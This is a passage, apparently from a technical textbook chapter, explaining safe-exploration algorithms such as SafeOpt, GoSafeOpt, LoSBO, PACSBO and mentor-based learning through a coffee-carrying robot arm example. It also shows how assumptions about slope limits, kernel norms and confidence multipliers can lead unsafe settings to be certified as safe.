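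For example, let *h* = 0, and suppose the tests at 0.5 metres per second give an interval from 1.0 to 1.8 centimetres. If the score can fall by at most 2 centimetres for each extra metre per second, it cannot fall below 0 within 0.5 metres per second of the tested speed, so SafeOpt certifies every speed up to 1.0. If the engineers assume a slope of 10 instead, SafeOpt certifies speeds only up to 0.6 from the same data, and the region extends a fifth as far on each side of the tested speed.

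More tests can recover some of that loss. Suppose the true score is 1.9 minus the speed, so the coffee spills above 1.9 metres per second, and that measurements are exact. With an assumed slope of 2, each test at the edge of the region extends the region by half of the remaining distance to 1.9. With an assumed slope of 10, each test extends it by a tenth. Covering 99% of the original distance takes 7 tests with a slope of 2 and 44 with a slope of 10.

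Some of the loss can be permanent because SafeOpt works with a finite list of settings. If the list has a speed every 0.05 metres per second, an assumed slope of 10 requires a score of at least 0.5 at one speed to certify the next. The region then stops growing at 1.45 metres per second, whereas with an assumed slope of 2 it reaches 1.85. Underestimating the slope is more dangerous than overestimating it, because an underestimate can lead the rule to certify speeds that spill the coffee.

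### Which setting SafeOpt tests next

A certified setting can be worth testing because it might enlarge the region or because it might be the best setting. In each round, SafeOpt does the following:

1. It updates the intervals and certifies any new settings that the Lipschitz rule allows. Intervals never widen from one round to the next, so a certified setting stays certified.
2. It lists the *expanders*. These are certified settings that would certify something new if their true score turned out to equal the upper bound.
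3. It lists the *maximisers*. These are certified settings whose upper bound on the reward is at least as high as the best lower bound of any certified setting.
4. It tests whichever setting on either list has the widest interval.

In the coffee example with a slope of 2, a speed of 0.5 is an expander because the upper bound on its score is 1.8, and a true score that high would certify speeds up to 1.4 instead of 1.0. But SafeOpt would probably try a certified speed of 0.9 first, because that speed is untested and so has a wider interval.

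Suppose three certified speeds have rewards between 3 and 5, between 4 and 6, and between 2 and 3.5. The second speed's reward is at least 4, so the third speed cannot be the best, and SafeOpt does not count it as a maximiser. SafeOpt may still test the third speed as an expander.

The original SafeOpt uses a single function for both reward and safety. This suits film recommendations, where a high rating is good and a rating below a threshold counts as unsafe. Later versions use separate functions, which suits the coffee arm better because the fastest safe speed is unlikely to be the one that keeps the coffee lowest in the cup.

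### What SafeOpt guarantees

SafeOpt's guarantee concerns a *reachable set*, which depends on the seed set, the slope *L* and a measurement error ε. The reachable set starts as the seed set. Each step adds every setting that the Lipschitz rule would certify if tests revealed the score of each setting already in the set to within ε, and the steps repeat until nothing new appears.

Sui and colleagues prove that two things hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every setting that SafeOpt tests is safe, and after enough tests, the setting with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best one in the reachable set. "Enough" means that the number of tests *t* satisfies

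*t* / (βγ) ≥ *C* (*R* + 1) / ε²,

where *R* is the number of settings reachable with exact measurements and *C* depends only on the noise. Because β and γ also grow with *t*, halving ε raises the required number by more than a factor of four.

The theorem gives no guarantee about safe settings outside the reachable set. Sui and colleagues point out that an algorithm that can learn the score only to within ε could never certify them by the Lipschitz rule. Like the earlier result that no method could safely go beyond CoCoRL's convex hull, this limit depends on what the method assumes. A variant of SafeOpt also certifies a setting when the Gaussian process's lower bound there is above the threshold. This can enlarge the region faster, and makes the method less sensitive to the choice of *L* but more dependent on the kernel.

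In simulations that matched these assumptions, Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions and started from 100 different safe seeds for each. SafeOpt very rarely tested an unsafe point, and so did a simpler rule that always tests the certified point with the highest upper bound. But the simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it doesn't favor low-reward points at the edge of the region, even when better points lie just beyond them.

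Film ratings gave similar results. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, SafeOpt's first four recommendations were *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. An algorithm with no safety constraint recommended a film below the threshold on its fourth try. This experiment used existing ratings, and another used existing recordings of stimulated muscles in injured rats, so neither put anyone at risk. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied SafeOpt to physical hardware, tuning a flying robot's controller given only the controller's structure and one safe set of parameters.

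### Gaps and irrelevant edges

Suppose the coffee sloshes over the rim at speeds between 1.2 and 1.4 metres per second, because the arm's motion matches the natural rhythm of the liquid, but stays in the cup from 1.4 to 1.8. SafeOpt will never certify the faster range. If the assumed slope is correct, a test cannot certify anything further away than the nearest unsafe speed, and with only speed to adjust, everything beyond the unsafe range is further away than that. With two or more settings to adjust, the region can grow around an unsafe patch, but it can never reach an area completely surrounded by unsafe settings.

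SafeOpt can also waste tests. An expander counts as useful if it might certify any new setting, even one that nobody would want. A square region of 20 by 20 settings has 76 settings along its edge. If the best setting lies just outside the upper right corner, only a few of those 76 help to reach it, but the algorithm may test settings along all four sides.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents StageOpt, an algorithm that uses its first tests to enlarge the safe region and the rest to look for the best setting inside it. In a clinical trial of spinal cord stimulation, StageOpt explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better stimulation pattern. Separating the two stages is convenient when comfort and benefit need different measurements, but StageOpt still expands the region in every direction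 during the first stage.

Goal-directed variants address this waste. An optimiser with no safety constraint proposes the setting that looks most promising. If that setting is already certified, the system tests it. If not, the system tests only certified settings that could help to certify the proposal, and it gives up on the proposal when none of them can. In the square example, nearly all the tests would then be in the upper right. The number of tests avoided depends on how good the proposals are, since a system that pursues a poor goal may also test along an irrelevant edge.

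### Crossing a gap with a backup controller

SafeOpt cannot stop a test once it has chosen a setting. But a real robot takes time to fail, and another controller can often take over before it does. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses such takeovers to reach separate safe regions.

GoSafe learns which combinations of controller setting and starting state are safe. This tells it both which controllers are safe from the usual starting position and which states each of them can recover from. It works in three stages:

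1. It runs SafeOpt on the controller settings, always from the usual starting position.
2. It varies the starting position as well, to learn more states from which some known controller can keep the robot safe.
3. It tries uncertified controllers from anywhere in the range. If the robot comes close to the boundary of the states with a known backup, the backup takes over.

If an uncertified controller finishes its run without an intervention, GoSafe adds it to the certified set and explores the area around it. An intervention shows only that GoSafe could not confirm that the controller was safe, so the algorithm may try the same controller again when the set of recoverable states grows.

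Baumann and colleagues tested this on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm must balance upright. They tuned two controller parameters. SafeOpt stayed in the region where it began, while GoSafe found a second region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. Reaching the second region required 100 extra tests to learn the backup states and many runs that the backup cut short. A method that only discouraged unsafe tests found a similar optimum in 28 tests in one run and 18 in another, but the pole fell 10 times in the first run and 7 times in the second.

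GoSafe's guarantee covers a controller in a separate region only if its whole path stays within states that have a safe backup. A good controller that briefly leaves those states would trigger an intervention every time, so GoSafe would never certify it.

GoSafe's second stage also becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) say in *GoSafeOpt* that more than three is already challenging. Their method gets backup states from runs it would do anyway. If a controller completes a safe run, the same controller would also be safe from any state the robot passed through, because what happens next depends only on the current state. GoSafeOpt stores all these states with the controller that produced them.

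During a risky test, the robot measures its state at short intervals and compares it with the stored ones. Let ℓ be the lower bound on the safety score for a stored controller, *L* the largest rate at which the score can change with the state, and *m* the furthest the robot can move before the next measurement. The test may continue only while some stored state satisfies

ℓ ≥ *L* × (distance to the stored state + *m*).

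With ℓ = 0.3, *L* = 2 and *m* = 0.02, the robot must stay within 0.13 of a stored state, or the backup takes over. The rule works for constraints that depend on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to a wall, but not for limits on accumulated damage, because the damage before the switch and the damage after it can each be within the limit while their sum exceeds it.

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a seven-joint robot arm:

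| Task | Parameters tuned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position (simulation, 20 runs of 200 tests) | 2 | Found a separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best score from a grid search; SafeOpt barely improved on its starting controller |
| Follow a path (simulation, 20 runs of 200 tests) | 4 | Beat a version of SafeOpt built for more parameters, with no unsafe tests |
| Follow a path beside a wall (physical arm, 3 runs of 50 tests) | 3 | Beat the same version of SafeOpt, with no unsafe tests |

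In the reaching task, GoSafeOpt failed in about 4 of every 4,000 tests, so about 99.9% were safe. The failures happened during ordinary SafeOpt steps inside a newly found region, not during the risky tests with a backup. SafeOpt had no failures in this task, but it never entered that region.

On the physical arm, the best controller was stiffer than the manufacturer's and followed the path more accurately. In two of the three directions, its stiffness was 1.2 times the manufacturer's value, the highest the search allowed, so an even stiffer setting might have done better. The team could not show that this task had separate safe regions. They also acknowledge that the assumptions behind the guarantee are hard to verify in practice. They chose the kernel, β and the distance rule with the help of a simulator, then adjusted most of them in careful experiments on the arm.

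### Returning to states that worked before

Ugo Rosolia and Francesco Borrelli also store past states, but they use them to plan rather than to interrupt tests. Their *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2018) concerns machines that repeat a task and whose motion a model can predict, such as a racing car driving laps. *Model predictive control* plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. A short plan can end badly, for example with the car going too fast for a bend just beyond it.

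Rosolia and Borrelli prevent this by storing every state from every successful lap, along with the time the car took to finish from there. A new plan may pass through states the car has never visited, as long as they obey the known constraints, but it must end in a stored state. From that state, the car can always finish by repeating what it did before.

Suppose the first lap took 40 seconds, and the car reached a certain position and speed after 15 seconds, with 25 to go. If the planner finds a way to reach the same position and speed in 13 seconds, the car can finish in 38. The states on the faster route are then added to the stored set, so the planner has more states to aim for on the next lap.

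If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the car, the planner can always find a valid plan, and no lap is slower than the one before. The stored states form a controlled-invariant set because a recorded control leads from each state to the next. For linear systems with convex constraints, the planner can also aim for any point in the convex hull of the stored states, which is a much larger set obtained from the same number of laps.

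The method first needs one successful lap. A gust of wind or an error in the model can then push the car away from every stored state. The method can also miss a better route. For example, a car that has always passed an obstacle on the left will try the right only if a single plan is long enough to go round the obstacle and rejoin a stored state.

### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

A person who knows how coffee behaves may be able to judge without a test whether a 25-degree tilt would spill it. A system that can ask such a person can learn about cases it could not safely test, including ones on the far side of a gap, but deciding when to ask is difficult.

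Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh gave one precise version of the problem in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). Cases arrive one at a time, in an order the learner doesn't control. For each case, the learner either predicts the answer or outputs "I don't know", in which case it receives the answer. With high probability, every prediction must be accurate to within a chosen tolerance, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed limit.

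If there are finitely many possible rules and one of them is correct, the learner can keep every rule that fits the answers so far and predict only when they all agree. When they disagree, it asks for the answer, which eliminates at least one rule, so *N* rules lead to at most *N* − 1 questions. Chou and colleagues follow the same principle when they sort cases into safe, unsafe and unsure.

In the coffee example, suppose the largest safe tilt is a whole number of degrees from 12 to 39. That gives 28 possibilities, so the arm asks at most 27 questions. It needs all 27 if the proposed tilts happen to be 13, 14, 15 and so on, and every one is safe. If it could choose its own questions, it could halve the possibilities each time and finish in 5.

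A strong assumption about shape can let a learner learn a lot from a few questions. If the answer is an exact weighted sum of three measurements with unknown weights, asking about three independent cases determines the weights. The learner can then predict every other case, including those far outside the convex hull of the cases it has seen.

Other problems need very many questions. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 combinations opens a lock. A learner that must never be wrong may have to ask about 999 of them, while a learner that may make mistakes can always predict "closed" and be wrong about only one. A system that has to avoid one unknown dangerous combination may also have to ask about all but one, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra yes-or-no feature.

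Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, who described the problem of conservative concepts, also proposed research on *inductive ambiguity identification*, in which a system would detect cases where its training data leave the answer open and notify a person. Suppose all twenty coffee demonstrations were both level and slow. The data would fit a rule against tilting, a rule against speed, or both. Asking a person about a path that is level but fast would help show which rule applies.

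As with the convex hull in high dimensions, a system that considers every rule that fits the data will find almost every new case doubtful, so it asks constantly. If it considers only a few rules, it asks less, but the correct rule may not be among them. The rules it does consider can then all classify an unsafe case as safe, and the system accepts that case without asking.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

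A system can ask fewer questions if it is allowed to make occasional mistakes that each carry little risk. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out conditions under which this is possible. In their model, an agent sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

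Multiplying the probabilities over all *T* steps gives the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach 0 as *T* grows.

They first prove that this is impossible in general, even if the mentor is perfectly safe and similar situations carry similar risks. For the proof, they divide the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section gives no information about the next.

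Suppose the agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and can ask 1,000 questions. Even if every question goes to a different section, the agent has to guess in the other 9,000 and is wrong in about half of them. With the slope of the risk set to 1, a wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. The agent takes about 450,000 such actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 80,000, compared with 1 for the mentor.

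To rule out such cases, Plaut and colleagues make several assumptions:

- The mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe as the right action in a similar one. The loss is at most *L* times the distance between the situations. They call this *local generalisation*.
- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows. The class must not be so flexible that it can produce every possible pattern of answers, as it could in the example with the sections. A rule with a single cutoff meets this condition.
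- Situations do not cluster too tightly around points that an opponent could choose. For some simpler classes of policy, the proof does not need this assumption.
- The agent can measure how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one where it has already asked.

Unlike SafeOpt, the agent does not need to know *L*, although its regret bound grows in proportion to *L*. It also doesn't need to know how to represent situations as points in space, as long as it can get the distances between them. Much of the difficulty therefore moves to the distance measure. If a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray is harmless and a 3.1-millimetre spot is not, the measured distance between the two must be large.

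The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a distance rule. The learner proposes an action and improves by occasionally asking the mentor at random. If the mentor has taken the proposed action in some stored situation within a distance ε of the current one, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the distance rule limits the risk of each mistake to *L*ε.

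*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to many different learners. If *n* numbers describe a situation, ε is *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)) and the agent asks roughly *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) questions. For *T* = 1,000,000 steps and *n* = 2, leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent asks 100,000 random questions and makes about 10 mistakes. The distance ε is 0.01, so those mistakes add about 0.1 × *L* to the risk. The agent asks another 10,000 or so questions about unfamiliar situations, so most of its questions are random checks.

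The number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, but only just if *n* is large. The same formula, again without constants, gives the following:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 20 | 72% | 10⁴² |

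The risk bound shrinks at the same slow rate. It also contains a logarithm of *T*, which is about 14 for a million steps. With this factor included and the other constants set to 1, the bound for *n* = 2 is above 1, so it gives no information about a run of that length. The theorem shows that an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient in the long run, but it doesn't give engineers a usable limit on the risk. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

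The 2025 paper also extends the result from safety to reward. Trial and error fails when an agent's first action leads permanently to either a good place or a bad one and nothing indicates which, because an agent that chooses wrongly can't try again. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under the same main assumptions, the average reward per step of an agent with a mentor approaches the mentor's, even when the agent can never return to an earlier state. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an unlimited number of possible states.

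Some experimental evidence also suggests that asking helps. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which agents can learn to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin, because the two coincide during training. They compared several ways of deciding when to ask, and found that asking consistently improved performance. In a summary, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2024) answers "mostly yes" to whether asking solves the problem, but adds that current methods have "substantial weaknesses".

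### When the helper is wrong

All of Plaut and colleagues' guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they don't ensure safety if the mentor is unsafe. Suppose the mentor's actions carry a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per step. Over a million steps, the mentor has about 1 chance in 22,000 of avoiding catastrophe. An agent with almost no regret could then be almost certain to cause one. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

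A mentor who is safe but not very skilled is less of a problem. The agent's guaranteed reward is then no better than the mentor's, though the agent may do better in practice. Plaut and colleagues note that Vanessa Kosoy proved a stronger result in 2019 for a finite number of states. She showed that the agent can eventually do as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

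The theorems also don't cover a mentor who is usually right but sometimes makes mistakes. They assume a fixed policy that gives the same answer in the same situation, and people who are tired or in a hurry don't behave that way. A wrong answer can affect later steps because the algorithm stores it. Whenever the learner proposes the same action in a situation within a distance ε of the stored one, the agent takes it without asking.

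## How unsafe points come to be certified as safe

An agent that has stored a mentor's mistake will repeat it with no sign of doubt. This is *false confidence*, in which a system treats unsafe cases as certified safe because its stated uncertainty is too small. It differs from a risk that the engineers have stated correctly and accepted. Suppose SafeOpt runs with δ = 0.01, which allows up to 1 run in 100 to include an unsafe test. If 80 of 10,000 runs include one, the guarantee has held, and engineers who find that too many should have chosen a smaller δ. If 2,800 do, the real risk was 28 times the one they accepted, because some assumption behind the 1% was wrong.

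It also matters whether a stated risk applies to each test or to the whole run. The method in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) guarantees safety separately for each test. If failures are independent, a 1% risk per test becomes about an 18% risk of at least one failure over 20 tests, so anyone who reads the 1% as the risk of the whole run greatly underestimates it.

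### Why implementers replaced the proven intervals

The width of SafeOpt's intervals depends on √β, the multiplier of the standard deviation in the earlier formula. A larger multiplier makes the algorithm more conservative but less likely to visit unsafe states, according to *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016).

With δ = 0.01, the multiplier in SafeOpt's original proof is about 171 at the first test, even if the tests can reveal very little about the score (γ = 1). If the standard deviation for the coffee's height is 0.1 centimetres, the interval extends 17 centimetres to each side, which is more than the height of most cups. Engineers therefore chose smaller multipliers, such as 2 in the quadrotor experiment, 3 in GoSafe and 4 in an early version of GoSafeOpt. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*,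 write that every implementation they know of uses a shortcut of this kind, which voids the theoretical guarantee.

Mathematicians have since proved much narrower intervals. Fiedler and colleagues recommend one from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, with the multiplier

*B* + (*R*/√λ) × √(2 ln(det(*I* + *K*/λ)/δ)).

*B* is an upper limit on the complexity of the score function, *R* limits the size of the measurement noise, and λ is the noise variance the model assumes. *K* is a table of how strongly the model links each pair of tested settings, and *I* is the identity matrix. If the kernel gives untested settings a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then for *B* = 10 and δ = 0.01 the multiplier is about 14 after one test and at most 24 after twenty.

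The multiplier has a large effect on coverage. Suppose tests of the coffee arm at 0.5 metres per second give an estimated score of 1.4 centimetres with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the score can fall by at most 2 centimetres for each extra metre per second. With a multiplier of 2, the lower bound is 1.3 and SafeOpt certifies speeds up to 1.15. With a multiplier of 14, it certifies speeds up to 0.85, and with 30, the lower bound is below zero, so it certifies no new speeds.

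### What happened with a multiplier of 2

Fiedler and colleagues generated random functions with a complexity of exactly 10, for which the proven multiplier is always above 10, and tried a multiplier of 2 instead. They first tested the intervals alone. For each of 100 functions, they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process to each set and checked whether the whole function lay inside the intervals. On average, at least part of the function lay outside them in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the intervals must have failed nearly always for some functions and hardly ever for others. According to the paper's description, the measurements came from only a quarter of the range they checked, so many failures may have been in places with no data nearby.

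An interval can fail without causing an unsafe test, because the function may lie above the interval or SafeOpt may never test near the point of failure. The team therefore also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with a correct limit on the slope. On the worst of the 100 functions, 28.62% of runs included an unsafe test, and the average across all the functions was 3.95%.

The table compares this shortcut with the proven multiplier at three values of *B*. Final performance is the chosen setting's height above the safety threshold, as a share of the best setting's height.

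| Version of SafeOpt | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 2 | 2% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Proven multiplier, *B* = 2.5 (too low) | 3% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 89% |
| Proven multiplier, *B* = 10 (correct) | 30% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Proven multiplier, *B* = 20 (too high) | 68% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

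The guarantee is supposed to hold for every function separately, so the average in the second row is not enough to show that it holds, even though 0.86% is below the promised 1%. An engineer tunes one machine, with one score function, and cannot tell whether that function is closer to the average or the worst case.

The shortcut is tempting because, as the third row shows, nearly a third of the runs never started even with the correct *B*, which no engineer would know.

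These were artificial functions of a single variable, so the percentages do not carry over to real machines. There is also some evidence from applications. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the family of methods that includes SafeOpt, cites a 2019 paper in which Wischnewski and colleagues attributed safety violations to badly chosen Gaussian process settings.

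### The number that nobody knows in advance

*B* is an upper bound on the function's *RKHS norm* (reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm), which measures how complex the function is relative to the chosen kernel. Roughly, every function in the model is a sum of bumps shaped like the kernel. A single bump of height 4 has a norm of 4. When bumps are far apart, the norm is the square root of the sum of their squared heights, so a function with two such bumps, of heights 3 and 4, has a norm of √(9 + 16) = 5.

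Suppose the coffee arm's score is made of those two bumps, and every test so far has been near one of them. Now add a dip 12 units deep at an untested speed, which is what a safety method needs to guard against. The norm rises from 5 to √(25 + 144) = 13, but the measurements stay the same. The data can therefore show that the norm is at least 5, but never that it is at most 5. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) also note in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that finite data generally give only an underestimate of the norm.

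Even an engineer who knew exactly how the machine behaves would struggle to guess the norm, because it depends on the kernel as well as the function. For a single sine wave, Wenzel and colleagues list norms of 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7 under three kernels from the same family. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound.

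Engineers who guess too low a value for the function's norm get safety violations, while too high a guess makes the search too cautious to progress. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) showed both effects in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, using a function with a norm of 5. SafeOpt made unsafe tests with a guess of 1 and failed to find the best setting in the time allowed with a guess of 25.

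Newer methods often keep the assumption. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes the norm is known. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known upper bound on it, and points out that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some structural assumption about the system. That seems right, so in practice an engineer needs to choose an assumption they can defend.

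### Limiting the slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose to drop the norm and rely on a limit *L* on the slope and a limit *E* on the measurement error. Their algorithm is LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. After measuring a score *y* at setting *x*, it certifies every setting *x*′ for which

*y* − *E* − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.

The true score at *x* is at least *y* − *E*, and it cannot fall faster than *L* allows. If both limits are correct, every certified setting is certain to be safe, not just safe with high probability. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which certified setting to test next, so a bad multiplier can waste tests but cannot cause a spill.

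On the same 100 functions, LoSBO made no unsafe tests, failed to start in only 0.02% of runs and reached a final performance of 91%, better than every version in the table. The perfect safety record is less informative than the performance figure, because the theorem guarantees safety when the limits are correct, and the team had calculated the slope limit from the true function and added 10%.

*Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (2022) gave SafeOpt a slope calculated from the true function, which engineers don't have, and warned that SafeOpt's results could be worse without such accurate information. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that the limits on slope and noise are both usually unknown.

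Measured slopes can mislead in the same way as measured norms. Suppose tests between 0.5 and 1.0 metres per second all fit a score of 1.9 minus the speed. The engineers measure a slope of 1 and double it to be careful. The score at 1.0 is 0.9, so LoSBO certifies speeds up to 1.45, ignoring noise. But if the coffee spills at speeds between 1.2 and 1.4, LoSBO has certified unsafe speeds, because the slope between 1.0 and 1.2 must average at least 4.5.

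Some systems change so abruptly that no useful slope limit exists. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its error by a constant at every step. After 100,000 steps, a constant of 0.9999 shrinks the error to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, while a constant of 1.0001 multiplies it by about 22,000. A slope limit steep enough to allow for this difference would prevent almost all exploration.

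The noise limit can also fail, because bell-shaped noise has no largest value. If the engineers set *E* at two standard deviations, each measurement has about a 2.3% chance of overstating the score by more than *E*. The chance that at least one of 20 measurements does so is about 37%, though most such errors would probably not lead to a spill.

A slope limit is still easier to defend than a norm. It has physical units, engineers can sometimes derive it from physics or a good simulator, and a colleague can dispute it. The drawback is that LoSBO, unlike SafeOpt, has no proof that it will eventually find the best reachable setting.

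### Estimating the norm from data

PACSBO, the algorithm in Tokmak, Schön and Baumann's paper, still uses the norm but estimates it during the search. It generates many random functions with computable norms that fit the measurements so far, averages those norms and adds a margin for sampling error. It then checks that its value of *B* is at least that large. With few measurements the random functions vary widely, so the estimate is high, and it falls as data accumulate. For three example functions with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable values of *B* were 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

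The guarantee assumes that the true function's norm is no higher than the average norm of the random functions. But the programmers decide how tall the random bumps can be, so a real function that dips deeply enough where it hasn't been measured violates the assumption. The paper acknowledges that such functions exist, especially when the true norm is large and there are few measurements.

The 2025 method instead assumes that the true norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. If so, a value near the top of 1,000 generated norms is probably above the true norm. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for 2, or 1%, while the team's settings allowed 10%. However, the test functions were generated in much the same way as the functions used for the estimate, so the assumption was nearly true by construction.

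Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that a coffee arm's score function is fixed and that nobody can sample from the process that produced it. Assuming that the function was drawn at random therefore amounts to a prior belief about what it is like. With a 10% allowance for a wrong norm and 1% for a wrong interval, the theorem guarantees a safe run with a probability of only about 89%. Engineers can choose stricter settings, but these widen the intervals.

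In experiments so far, the method made only safe tests in 30 trials on a physical pendulum and stayed safe in six simulated tasks whose conditions the team had changed after training the starting policies. It also explored further than SafeOpt in the harder tasks, partly because it estimates separate norms for small neighbourhoods around the tested settings. Functions are often smooth in these neighbourhoods and irregular only in the unsafe areas that the algorithm avoids anyway.

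Wenzel and colleagues' more recent estimator has a firmer mathematical basis but needs much better data. The simplest function that fits a set of points has a norm below the true one, and this norm rises as the grid of points becomes finer. The estimator fits a curve to the rise and extrapolates it. In 16 cases where the true norm was known, the estimated upper bound was at or above it 15 times and fell short by about 0.002% once. This took up to 513 noise-free evaluations for functions of one variable and up to 6,561 for functions of two. That many evaluations can be practical when the function is a program, such as a slow controller that engineers want to replace with a fast approximation. On the coffee arm, evaluating the whole grid would mean running the arm at speeds that spill the coffee.

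### Errors that the intervals leave out

A correct norm does not help if the data or the problem description is wrong. The system's stated uncertainty then stays small because it does not account for such errors.

A common assumption is that the safe region is convex, which can be false. Suppose the coffee spills whenever the tilt in degrees times the speed in metres per second exceeds 8. One demonstrator tilts the cup by 20 degrees at a speed of 0.2, and another tilts it by 2 degrees at a speed of 2. Both products are 4, so both demonstrations are safe. Their convex hull includes a tilt of 11 degrees at a speed of 1.1, where the product is about 12 and the coffee spills. 71% of the line between the two demonstrations is unsafe. More demonstrations would not correct the mistake, because adding a point never shrinks a convex hull.

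An unsafe action can also succeed by chance in a demonstration. Suppose the owner will accept at most one spill in 1,000 runs, and a certain tilt spills the coffee once in 50. Twenty runs at that tilt have about a 67% chance of ending without a spill, in which case the software would record all twenty as safe. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a spill. Discarding failed attempts from a dataset makes the problem worse, because even a tilt that spills half the time then appears only in successful recordings. Methods that take the outermost demonstrations as the edge of the safe region are especially prone to this error, because those demonstrations are likely to be the riskiest.

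Another cause of false certification is a missing feature. Suppose the software records tilt and speed but not how full the cup is. In a cup 8 centimetres across, a slow tilt of 12 degrees raises the coffee on the low side by about 0.85 centimetres. All the demonstrations used cups filled to 1.5 centimetres below the rim, so 12 degrees was safe every time. If someone fills the cup to half a centimetre below the rim, the same tilt spills the coffee. The software receives the same tilt and speed in both cases, so it rates the second as safe with the same confidence as the first.

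The environment can also change after the data are collected. Suppose SafeOpt has certified a setting with a score of 0.3 centimetres, and wear in the arm's joints lowers the score by 0.01 centimetres a day. After 30 days the setting has no margin left, and soon afterwards the arm spills the coffee. The setting is still certified, because SafeOpt never removes a setting from the certified list. The 2026 review describes two main remedies. Engineers can include time in the model, so that old measurements count for less, or they can delete old data, as one team did when tuning a quadcopter whose behaviour changed. Including time requires some idea of how fast the system changes. If engineers delete the old data, the algorithm has to start again from a seed set that may no longer be safe.

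### Whether excessive caution leads to shortcuts

The history of SafeOpt suggests that an overly conservative guarantee can make systems less safe, because engineers replace it with something that has no guarantee. The evidence that they replace it is strong. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no exceptions to this practice in 2024, and the 2026 review finds that most practical applications set the multiplier to a constant such as 2 or 3.

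There is weaker evidence about why people use smaller multipliers than the theory requires. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) gives a first-hand account, defending its multiplier as safe in practice and more efficient for exploration than the theoretical value. The 2022 paper on information-theoretic exploration chose a per-test guarantee, which is weaker but still justified, because the bound was less conservative. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, write only that the large constants in one proven bound and the difficulty of evaluating another "might explain" the habit. None of these papers surveyed engineers.

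Conservatism is probably only part of the reason engineers use constants. They have kept using them even though narrower proven intervals are now available, and an engineer who doesn't know the norm cannot calculate any of the proven intervals.

It is also unclear how much harm the shortcuts do. Many teams have used a constant multiplier on real hardware and reported success. Fiedler and colleagues accept that this often makes the algorithm usefully cautious, but they object to calling it a guarantee. An engineer could try several multipliers on the machine and keep one that causes no failures, but any failures during these trials would be accidents that SafeOpt was supposed to prevent.

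## What a statistical guarantee of safety promises

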